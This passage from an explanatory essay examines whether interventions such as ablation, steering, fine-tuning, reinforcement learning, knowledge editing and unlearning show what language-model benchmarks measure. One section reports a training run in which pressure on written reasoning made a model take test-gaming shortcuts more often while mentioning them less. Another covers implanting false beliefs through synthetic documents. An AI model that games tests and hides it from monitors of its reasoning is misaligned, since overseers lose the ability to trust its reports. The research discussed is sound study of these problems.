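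*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (Song, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) did include random controls. Models solve fewer of the same mathematics problems in Thai or Korean than in English. Song and colleagues suspected that such languages only weakly activate features that the model uses for mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few of the many thousands of features it has learned. They looked for features that were active in correct English solutions but absent from failed solutions to the same problems in the other language.

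They call a set of features sufficient if adding it improves answers in the weaker language, necessary if suppressing it makes English answers worse, and specific if random features don't have these effects. (That last test is a matched control. It doesn't show whether other abilities stay the same.) On 311 competition problems, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 9B changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

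| Intervention | Thai | Korean | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chosen features | +1.0 | +3.2 | +3.5 |
| Add random features | −0.4 | −2.4 | +4.1 |
| Push in the opposite direction | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Suppress the chosen features in English | −2.9 | −6.8 | −4.8 |
| Suppress random features in English | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.4 |

In the last two rows the model always works in English, and the columns show which language pair the features came from.

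Song and colleagues conclude that the controls fail to reproduce either effect, but in Vietnamese random features helped more than the chosen ones. In Thai, the one-point gain amounts to three more problems solved. The evidence for sufficiency therefore comes mostly from Korean, at least in this comparison. The evidence for necessity is stronger, since suppressing the chosen features did more harm than suppressing random ones for all three pairs, though only slightly more for Thai.

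Even for the better result, it is unclear what the features do. Of the 28 features for Korean, 25 were active in both languages, and the ones the researchers could interpret responded to things like quantities, the equals sign and words such as "per". These features could be involved in steps of a calculation or could just respond to mathematical writing. Song and colleagues selected features separately for each benchmark and didn't test whether features selected for mathematics also help with, say, logic puzzles.

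### One attribute or many steps?

The best of these experiments have found causes of particular steps, such as recalling that Dallas is in Texas, looking up whether B is true, or adding 20, 80 and 160. Nobody has yet found a single attribute that causes scores on varied reasoning tests.

An intervention that lowers such an attribute should lower the scores on all the reasoning tests, in proportion to their loadings, and should hardly affect a test of recall. Merullo and colleagues' edit did not produce this pattern. The mathematics score fell by about 30%, while the logic score fell by almost nothing. Someone who believes in a general reasoning ability can answer that the edit damaged only arithmetic, not reasoning. That is consistent with the data, but it means that an intervention on reasoning has yet to be found.

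Hong and colleagues' direction is the most general candidate, because it affected mathematics in several languages as well as reasoning questions from many subjects. If it controls a mode of answering, it would still cause differences in score, but a higher score after steering would mean that the model had worked out more of its answers, not that it had become a better reasoner. Researchers could test this by steering the model on problems where it already writes out its reasoning without steering but gets it wrong. Steering should help little on these problems if it only changes the mode of answering, and more if it increases ability.

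A fairly simple experiment would also provide direct evidence on the question. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used versions of Qwen3-14B, but they ranked heads in different ways and tested them on different problems. Someone could remove each set of heads separately from a single version of the model and run both GSM8K and the logic problems. If removing each set lowered only the score on the test originally used with it, and no backup heads had hidden a shared effect, the two tests would depend on largely different steps. If removing each set lowered both scores, the researchers would still have to compare the sets with equally damaging heads from the same layers, and include a test that requires looking things up in a text but no inference. Word problems and logic problems both require a model to find information earlier in the prompt, and the heads might do no more than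 that.

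## Does fine-tuning change the attribute or only the score?

A researcher who can't find the part of a network that does the reasoning can still try to make the whole network reason better. She fine-tunes it on reasoning problems and runs GSM8K again. If the training improved the model's reasoning, and reasoning causes GSM8K scores, the score should rise. But almost any training on word problems raises scores on word problems, so her predictions about other tests matter more. Better reasoning should also help with logic puzzles but not much with naming capitals. She can also train a model on faulty solutions and check whether its GSM8K and logic puzzle scores fall together.

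In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the model reads a problem with its solution, and a program shifts the weights slightly so that the solution becomes more probable. Nothing in this procedure singles out reasoning. A model can get better at the baker's problem by learning to keep track of the trays, by learning to write a bare number, or by memorising that the answer is 18. The effect on the score is the same, but the effects on other scores differ:

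| What the training changed | Example | What should happen to other scores |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute | The model learns to keep track of quantities | They rise on other reasoning tests, even in unfamiliar formats |
| Its expression | The model could already do this, and learns to write "18" instead of "eighteen rolls" | They rise on tests with the same obstacle, and the untrained model catches up if someone removes the obstacle another way |
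| Only the indicator | The model memorises the answers | They stay the same on new problems, even very similar ones |

The sleeping drug that lowered a patient's depression score belongs in the last row.

*Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) reports on a study by researchers at Google Research and the Technion, who found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts they tested. The models failed to recall about a third of the facts unless they could reason first. Training that only taught such a model to think before answering could therefore raise its quiz score considerably by improving its recall, without adding any facts.

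### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) used fine-tuning to find out why newer models score higher than older ones. Developers often know which benchmarks will be used to test their models. Some add question-and-answer examples to the training text, and others choose the text by its effect on benchmark scores. The paper calls this "training on the test task", which isn't cheating, unlike training on the test's own questions.

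They took 56 base models, which are models straight from their initial training on large amounts of text, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' reports began to mention such practices. They fitted this equation:

accuracy = chance level + slope × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + gap × newer + error

"Newer" is 1 for the later models and 0 for the earlier ones, so the gap is how much higher the newer models score at equal compute. The gap was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

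They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, statistically indistinguishable from zero, because the older models gained much more from the fine-tuning.

The researchers also created the gap on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies outscored the untouched originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. After both groups received further practice, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each test.

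So practice can produce the whole difference, but what does it change in the model? For MMLU there is good evidence that it changes expression. MMLU lists four options and asks the model to pick one. In the alternative, called cloze evaluation, the model sees only the question, and researchers check which option it finds most probable as a continuation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats on ARC, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The table gives the size of the gap between newer and older models in percentage points:

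| Benchmark | Options not listed | Options listed | Options listed, after the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions are the same in every column, so the newer models were apparently better at choosing from a list, not more knowledgeable. On MMLU, the gap shrank to 0.8 points when the options weren't listed. This matches the pattern in the table's row for expression, where the advantage appears only when the obstacle is present. Memorised MMLU questions would not explain a lead on ARC that depends on the format.

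The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well teach a model to reason. If the newer models were better at reasoning because they had seen more mathematics, giving every model the same training could still have closed the gap. Equal scores after fine-tuning therefore wouldn't mean that the models had been equally good at reasoning beforehand. On the causal account, an ability that a model gains by practising for the test is still an ability. To find out whether the older models gained one, researchers would have to check whether they also improved on reasoning tests that look nothing like word problems.

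Matched practice is still very useful for comparing models. Before it, every Pythia model scored at about chance on both tests, and the Qwen 1.5 family looked much better. Afterwards, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 improved with compute in nearly the same way. Sühr and colleagues count this among the advantages that AI researchers have over psychologists, who can't give all their test-takers the same education. But the adjusted score describes a different model from the one the researcher started with, so it is better evidence of what the original model could easily learn than of what it can do now.

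### Does reinforcement learning teach models to reason?

Developers train models to reason mainly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. The model learns only from its own attempts, which raises the question of whether it acquires a new ability or just uses an old one more often.

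Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to answer this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models outperformed their base models when k was small but did worse than them when k was large. This held across several model families and across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

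An invented example with two problems shows how both can be true. The base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero, because the model now always tries the method that works on the first problem. The average pass@k is then:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
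| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

On an ordinary benchmark, which usually counts one attempt, the trained model scores almost three times as high as the base model, even though the base model can solve every problem the trained model can.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and are limited by it. They also report that distillation, in which a model learns from the solutions of a stronger one, can add new patterns of reasoning. This strengthens their case because it suggests their method can detect a new ability when there is one.

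One weakness of the method is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues partly address this problem by also examining the written solutions, and they found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. But a language model gives almost any text some probability, so the significance of this finding depends on how probable those solutions were. If a base model would use a solution method only once in a billion attempts, it can hardly be said to have that method already.

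*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side, at least for training with a curriculum, which usually means starting with easier problems. The order could matter because reinforcement learning needs successes to reinforce. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 16 attempts during training, it has a 0.16% chance of any success. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on the hard one to 1 in 50, it has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and training can build on that. A limit that holds for one way of training therefore needn't hold for reinforcement learning in general. The finding by Yue and colleagues also concerns models from early 2025 and earlier, so it may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

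Part of the dispute is about what "ability" means. If it means reliable success, reinforcement learning clearly improves it. This is the sense that matters to a patient, for whom a surgeon who succeeds at an operation one time in fifty can't do it. If ability means that the model has the right method somewhere in its repertoire, the training may only change how often the model uses that method. Someone who says that GSM8K measures reasoning ability has to choose one meaning before the experiment, or either result will seem to confirm the claim.

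Steering provides another test. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, it raised LLaMA3-8B's GSM8K score by about four points. If steering could bring a base model up to the level of its fine-tuned version, the base model probably already had most of the ability. Researchers would have to check that the steering directions only activated methods the base model already had and did not supply answers or intermediate results from the fine-tuned model.

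The most convincing evidence for a new ability would be a trained model that regularly solves problems its base model fails to solve in thousands of attempts. The problems should be practically impossible to solve by guessing, such as writing a program that must pass many hidden checks.

### Pressure on the written reasoning

Training can also change an indicator while the attribute stays the same or changes in the opposite direction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes such a case. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Google analysed a training run in which the training pressure acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The attribute is the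 tendency to take shortcuts, and the indicator is how much the model writes about them.

During the run, language about shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number grew in line with those signs:

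| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the number of openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about a tenth, so much of the 61% drop in language about shortcuts probably came from the model writing less about shortcuts it still mentioned. Someone who looked only at the language would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

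Google also ran a comparable control without the pressure on the reasoning, in which the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure made the model write about shortcuts less, but it is not evidence that the pressure caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, which may have come from the rest of the training. The run was also small and not part of any production model.

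In the one-factor equation, an intervention on the attribute changes a model's position on it but does not change the loading. The training pressure on the model's reasoning seems to have changed the loading. At the start, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten shortcuts in its reasoning, so the reasoning was a fairly good indicator. By the end, it mentioned fewer than two in three. After such training, the same amount of talk about shortcuts corresponds to a greater tendency to take them, so comparing the model before and after training is misleading even if the indicator worked well before.

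### Controls for a fat-handed method

Fine-tuning is more fat-handed than most ablations. It can change every weight in the network, and it tends to make whichever changes reduce the error most easily. Fine-tuning on word problems may teach a model to reason, but it may also teach it to write longer answers, recognise common types of problem and stop after giving a number. The researcher chooses only the examples, not which of these the model learns.

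She can remove some side effects by training a second copy of the model on unrelated material. The copy should get the same number of examples, of the same length and in the same format, but without the reasoning. Questions about history with a paragraph of explanation and a date as the answer might do. Suppose the original model scores 40 on GSM8K, the copy trained on word problems scores 58, and the copy trained on history scores 52:

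effect of the reasoning material = 58 − 52 = 6

The remaining 12 points come from things that both courses taught, such as the answer format. If we had compared the first copy only with the original, we would have attributed all 18 points to reasoning. Subtracting the 12 points isolates the effect of reasoning only if the courses differ in nothing else, but the word problems also taught arithmetic. Training a third copy on bare sums would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of arithmetic.

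A dose series, in which copies of a model get different amounts of training, gives further evidence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested older models on MMLU after different amounts of multiple-choice practice. Small models usually score at chance on this test, and scores begin to rise only above a certain amount of training compute:

| Practice questions | Compute at which scores begin to rise (operations) |
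|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |

The threshold fell to less than a twentieth of its original level. Small models probably didn't learn so much law, chemistry and history from 64,000 questions. More likely, the models already contained some of the answers and learned how to pick them from a list. A quick gain from a little fine-tuning therefore suggests a change in expression, though a model might also learn a simple new skill quickly. The curve of scores against training examples is most useful if the researcher tracks several tests at once. If GSM8K scores jump after a few hundred examples and logic scores rise only after many thousands, the early jump probably didn't come from better reasoning.

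She also has to keep some kinds of task out of the training altogether, because removing copies of the test questions isn't enough. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check for copies, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark problems, including GSM8K, and looked for identical passages, near copies and similar meaning. Such a check guards against memorised answers, but it can't rule out an advantage like the one newer models had on MMLU, which they could get from practising on completely different questions.

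If the training tasks demonstrate the procedure that the held-out tasks require, an agent can improve by reusing a template. But a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn if the two sets of tasks have nothing in common. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents improve with experience on business tasks, therefore spreads individual rules over five training tasks and combines them in new ways in five test tasks from the same business. It also specifies beforehand what knowledge should carry over.

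To test whether training improves reasoning, a researcher could train a model on word problems about shops and journeys, then test it on seating puzzles and on family relationships described in words. Both require several steps, but neither has the numbers or the format of the training problems. If scores on both rise more than in the copy trained on history, and scores on a quiz about capitals don't, better reasoning is the most likely explanation. If they don't rise, the training may have improved only arithmetic, or the new problems may need another skill that the model lacks. To check for a missing skill, she can train another copy on a few seating puzzles. If that copy quickly learns to solve new ones, the model was able to learn such puzzles, but the word problems hadn't taught it what it needed.

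## Do editing and unlearning change what a model knows?

Knowledge of a single fact is a more manageable attribute than reasoning, because we can say fairly exactly what should change if someone alters it. Suppose a researcher edits a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If she has changed what the model knows, and not just its response to one prompt, a whole set of answers should follow:

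| Kind of question | Example | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Where would you go to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
| Reversed | Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower |
| Consequence | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| Task | Plan a walk that starts at the Eiffel Tower | A walk through Rome |
| Unrelated fact | Where is the Louvre? | Paris, as before |

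A quiz on only the tower's location can't distinguish a model that gives all of these answers from one that has merely learned to output "Rome" after "Eiffel Tower".

### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the researchers add noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which makes the right answer, "Seattle", less probable. They then keep the noise but restore one activation to its clean value:

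effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers accounted for most of this. Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks take in the subject and produce facts about it, which attention then carries to the end of the sentence. (These are the peaks that shrank when Zhang and Nanda swapped in another landmark instead of adding noise.)

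They tested the idea by rewriting facts in one such block. Their method, rank-one model editing or ROME, treats a weight matrix in the block as a lookup table. Multiplying the matrix by a "key", a list of numbers that identifies the subject, produces a "value", a list of numbers that holds what the model associates with it. ROME has three steps:

1. Find the key by running the model on the subject's name after various short texts and averaging the block's activations at the last token of the name.
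2. Search for a value that would make the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be.
3. Change the matrix so that the key now produces the new value, with as little disturbance to other keys as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. If W is the matrix, k the key, v the new value and C a summary of how keys vary in ordinary text, then

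new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose keys are pairs of numbers, values are single numbers, and C makes no difference. The matrix is (3, 5), the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0, 1), so their values are 3 and 5. To change the tower's value to 7, we add 4 × (1, 0) to the matrix and get (7, 5). The Louvre's value stays at 5, but the value of a landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) rises from 5.8 to 8.2 because its key partly overlaps with the tower's.

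Meng and colleagues tried this on thousands of false facts. On the direct prompt and on paraphrases, they counted how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. For similar subjects, such as other landmarks in the same city, they counted how often the true answer stayed ahead:

| GPT-2 XL | Direct prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22% | 25% | 78% |
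| After fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| After ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

ROME did well on paraphrases and did little harm to the model's answers about similar subjects. It failed on reversed questions, since changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answers about Seattle's landmarks. If ordinary training also stores the two directions separately, though, a one-way edit may have changed everything that "knowing the fact" amounts to in that direction. We should therefore compare an edited fact with facts the model learned in the usual way, rather than with what an ideal knower would know.

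### Editing where the fact is not

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME's success was evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stores its facts. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, they compared the tracing effect in a layer with how well ROME worked there. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

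Part of the reason may be that almost every edit worked. The average success was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was hardly more useful for other tasks, such as erasing or reinforcing a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variance. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variance beyond what the layer explained.

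Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has built up in others. Similarly, we can change what newspaper readers see by altering the reporter's draft, the editor's copy or the printing plate. Changing the story at the plate doesn't show that it originated there rather than with the reporter.

The edits therefore don't confirm the tracing results, though Hase and colleagues think tracing may still correctly show where the model carries a fact when nobody intervenes. Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best in roughly the layers that tracing had identified, but that was an average over many facts, and the match doesn't hold for individual ones. This weakens the case that they had found the cause of the model's answers, because it removes one argument for it. Changing certain weights still changes the answer, but we need to see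 the consequences of the edit before we can call it a change in knowledge.

### Following the consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a benchmark of such consequences. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother. The model should then be able to name the profession of Prince's sibling, and to name the new brother when the question describes Prince as the founder of Paisley Park Records. Its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same. They used only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions for which the model had known the original facts.

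Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the method. The edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same person, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". With ROME in GPT-2 XL, accuracy was only about 27% on logical consequences and 38% on questions that combined the edit with another fact. It was also 38% on facts about the same subject that should not have changed. The model had answered correctly on all of these facts before, so the edit damaged much of what it knew about the subject, which ROME's good score on similar subjects had not shown.

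The models could often draw the right conclusions when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This worked better than the interventions that changed the model's stored knowledge, and LLaMA scored 29 points higher on average than with ROME. Poor reasoning therefore doesn't explain all the failures of the edited model.

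Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, concentrated on questions that need a chain of two to four facts. In one example they changed the creator of the film character WALL-E to James Watt, who worked at the University of Glasgow, and moved the university's headquarters to Beijing. The model then had to say in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The table gives the results for GPT-J, including MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers:

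| | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions | Chain questions, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before editing, GPT-J answered only about 40% of these questions correctly, although it could recall every fact in the chains. A perfect edit should therefore give a score of about 40%. After editing with ROME, the model kept less than a fifth of its original score when it had to answer immediately, and about half when it wrote out its steps first.

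How ROME stores a fact may explain the difference. It stores the new headquarters under a key that the model produces when it processes "University of Glasgow". The question about WALL-E doesn't contain that name, so the key may never occur in the edited layer. If the model writes out its steps, the name appears in the text and the model can retrieve the edited fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, from 2026, is suitably designed to test this because it separates questions in which the edited fact comes first from those in which it comes second.

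*DeepEdit* (2024) found that when researchers pool the edits for a standard set of 3,000 MQuAKE questions, the edits contradict each other and make 998 of the expected answers wrong. Some other results on MQuAKE therefore need to be interpreted more carefully. The figures in the table don't have this problem because they come from editing for one question at a time.

### Do newer methods do better?

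Later work has mostly made the direct edits look worse. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that a common way of testing had inflated success rates. Researchers fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and checked whether it predicted the next token. If the answer is "Saint Petersburg", the model is given "Saint" before it has to predict "Petersburg", even if it would have started with "Moscow". When models had to write the answers themselves, every method scored lower.

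In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on newer models from the Qwen and Llama families. For example, they changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, then had the models complete a sentence about what her native language is *not*. The edited models still answered "English", even when the edit itself had used the negated sentence. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits link a name to a word, largely regardless of the words between them. But an unedited model might also complete "The Eiffel Tower is not in" with "Paris", so edited facts should again be compared with facts learned in ordinary training. This objection applies less to their other test, in which the edited models did much worse when they had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. That task requires the same knowledge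 but a different word as the answer.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reran RippleEdits on a small scale and found that editing still damages neighbouring facts. After an edit, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were between 41% and 65% accurate on facts about the same subject that should not have changed. The scores cover only successful edits, as few as 18 in some conditions, so they don't support a ranking of models or methods.

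Fine-tuning on artificial documents has been much more successful. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to give Llama 3.3 70B false beliefs, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The methods were stating the false fact in the model's instructions, editing the model with a recent method related to ROME, and fine-tuning it on 40,000 artificial documents that took the false fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

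They then tested whether the model would use the belief in tasks that didn't mention it. They had it write the software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They also challenged the belief by telling the model it had been trained on something false and by having another model argue with it. The direct edits did poorly on all of these tests. Instructions got the model to use the false temperature in the tasks, but it abandoned the belief when challenged. The model trained on documents generally used the false temperature and defended it.

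The documents also changed the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones by their activations, and it labelled most of the implanted facts as true. A stricter version, trained on both true and false implanted facts, still identified most of the false ones, but not the most plausible. Implanting facts this way worked less well for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

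These results are the best evidence so far that an intervention can change something like knowledge of a fact. However, the documents described a whole world in which the false fact was true, including some of its implications. If one of them discussed burns in bakeries, the model could give the expected answer about bakery safety without inferring it from the false fact. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents spread a belief much further than paraphrases of one description, but this could be because the model inferred more or because the documents stated more of the implications. Leaving all mention of safety out of the documents and then testing the model on it would help to distinguish these explanations.

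### Gone or only hidden?

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model. Some methods train the model in reverse, so that the unwanted text becomes less probable, while others scramble its activations on the unwanted topic or teach it wrong answers. All of them can lower a quiz score, but a model may score badly either because it has lost the knowledge or because it no longer gives the answer, just as a person may do badly on a quiz by forgetting a date or by refusing to give it.

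Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the weights after unlearning would have been no different, apart from chance, had the answer been the other year. In the language of information theory,

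I(weights after unlearning; answer) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger used a test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of events in the twentieth century. Then they retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model suddenly gets the remaining years right, it must have had them all along. They measured

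recovery = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's initial training, recovery was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so a model that only guessed would still have a recovery well above zero. But if the original model scores 80%, a recovery of 88% means a score of about 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. This means unlearning had made most of the knowledge hard to reach without removing it.

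The experiment has unusually good controls. Deeb and Roger invented birthdays for invented people, then took a model that had never seen them and retrained it on some of the birthdays. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, so retraining didn't teach the missing answers. They also built a model with knowledge they knew was hidden. They taught it birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the upper half. Its accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

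Removal seems possible in some cases. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them in the usual way, recovery stayed below 35% for two of the three methods, about what a model that had never learned the birthdays would reach. They warn that tests on freshly taught facts may therefore make an unlearning method look more effective than it is. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) also reports a case of seemingly irreversible forgetting that left the rest of the model usable. More often, though, it found that small changes near the output sharply lowered the scores while the features inside the network stayed intact.

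Low recovery doesn't prove removal either, because a model might hide each fact in a separate way that retraining on other facts doesn't undo. The test also requires independent facts, so it wouldn't work for programming or reasoning, where practice on some problems teaches a model to solve others. According to *K-Bench* (2026), unlearning methods that change weights still rely on the assumption that answers to held-out questions are a good enough sign of what knowledge remains.

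Damage from unlearning also spreads to neighbouring topics. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge, using questions at increasing distances from the removed topics. All eight did the most damage close to the target and less further away, so a model made to forget parts of virology might also do worse on allergies. Some of this damage could follow from the missing knowledge itself, since knowledge of one topic may depend on knowledge of another. But each method had its own pattern of damage, which was nearly identical across four models. If the losses followed only from the missing knowledge, they shouldn't depend so much on the method used to remove it.

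### Models that never learned

The cleanest way to get a model that lacks some piece of knowledge is to keep that knowledge out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on all the text, and for others they first filtered out documents that might contain hazardous biological knowledge, which removed about 8% of the main training set with either version of the filter. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text.

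The filtered models scored at about chance on questions about the removed topics when the prompt didn't list answer options. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. Even after O'Brien and colleagues trained them on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, they resisted relearning far better than models that had undergone unlearning.

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on an unwanted topic, to the unfiltered model. When they then fine-tuned this model on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to the topic, much of its knowledge of the topic quickly came back. The filtered models learned nothing about the topic from the same articles. The articles therefore hadn't taught the circuit-broken model the answers, which must still have been in its weights.

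In another test, each question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, so they lacked the facts but could still read and use a text about them. The circuit-broken models often failed even with the abstract. Circuit breaking had disrupted their handling of the whole topic, so we can learn little about their knowledge in particular from a low score.

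For a test of knowledge, the filtered models are a control group. If the test measures knowledge of the topic, the filtered models should score at chance and their unfiltered twin should do better. The gap is evidence for a between-model claim because the researchers created the difference in knowledge themselves. The control group can also expose a poor test. On the multiple-choice benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues started from, the unfiltered model scored about 50%, but always choosing the longest option would have scored 46%. They had to remove the questions that models could guess without reading them before the comparison was informative.

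Filtering is also fat-handed, since it removes more than its target. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) mentions a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, though more than half of what it removed was something else. The paper instead proposes steering unwanted knowledge into a designated set of weights during training, so that researchers can delete those weights afterwards. Even knowledge from documents that the filter has mislabelled then partly ends up in the right weights. Researchers could also compare one network before and after the deletion, whereas filtering always requires two networks.

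A filtered model may also know a little about the subject removed from its training text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content token by token, which did less harm to other abilities than removing whole documents. Their largest filtered models did about as well on medicine as unfiltered models trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

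Partial ignorance could be useful for studying tests. Researchers could train a series of models on text from which they had removed none, half, nine tenths or all of the material about one subject, for example the rivers of South America. Scores on a quiz about those rivers should fall as more material is removed, while scores on African rivers should hardly change. The model that saw none of the material would also provide a baseline for unlearning. If a supposedly unlearned model learned about the rivers much faster than this one from the same training, it had probably never forgotten them.

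## Can interventions show that something else is driving the score?

On the biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues started from, a model could beat chance just by choosing the longest option. Length has nothing to do with biology, so a researcher could rewrite the options to be equally long and run the benchmark again. This reverses the causal test, because she changes something that should not affect the score. If the score changes anyway, it has a cause that the benchmark's makers didn't intend.

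Such a cause may be an extra cause, which affects the score alongside the attribute and is part of the error in the one-factor equation. Or it may be a replacement cause, in which case the attribute doesn't affect the score and its loading is zero. Under the 2004 definition, a benchmark can still be valid with an extra cause but not with a replacement cause.

### From 80 to 74, or from 80 to 35

Suppose a model scores 80 on a reasoning benchmark with four options per question, and 74 once all the options are equally long. Guessing would score 25, so the model lost 6 of its 55 points above chance. Length was therefore not essential to most of its score. The other 49 points may come from reasoning or from another cue, such as wrong options that tend to contain the word "always".

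Six points can still change which of two models scores higher. If a second model scores 76 with or without the cue, the first model leads by 4 points on the original benchmark and trails by 2 on the rewritten one.

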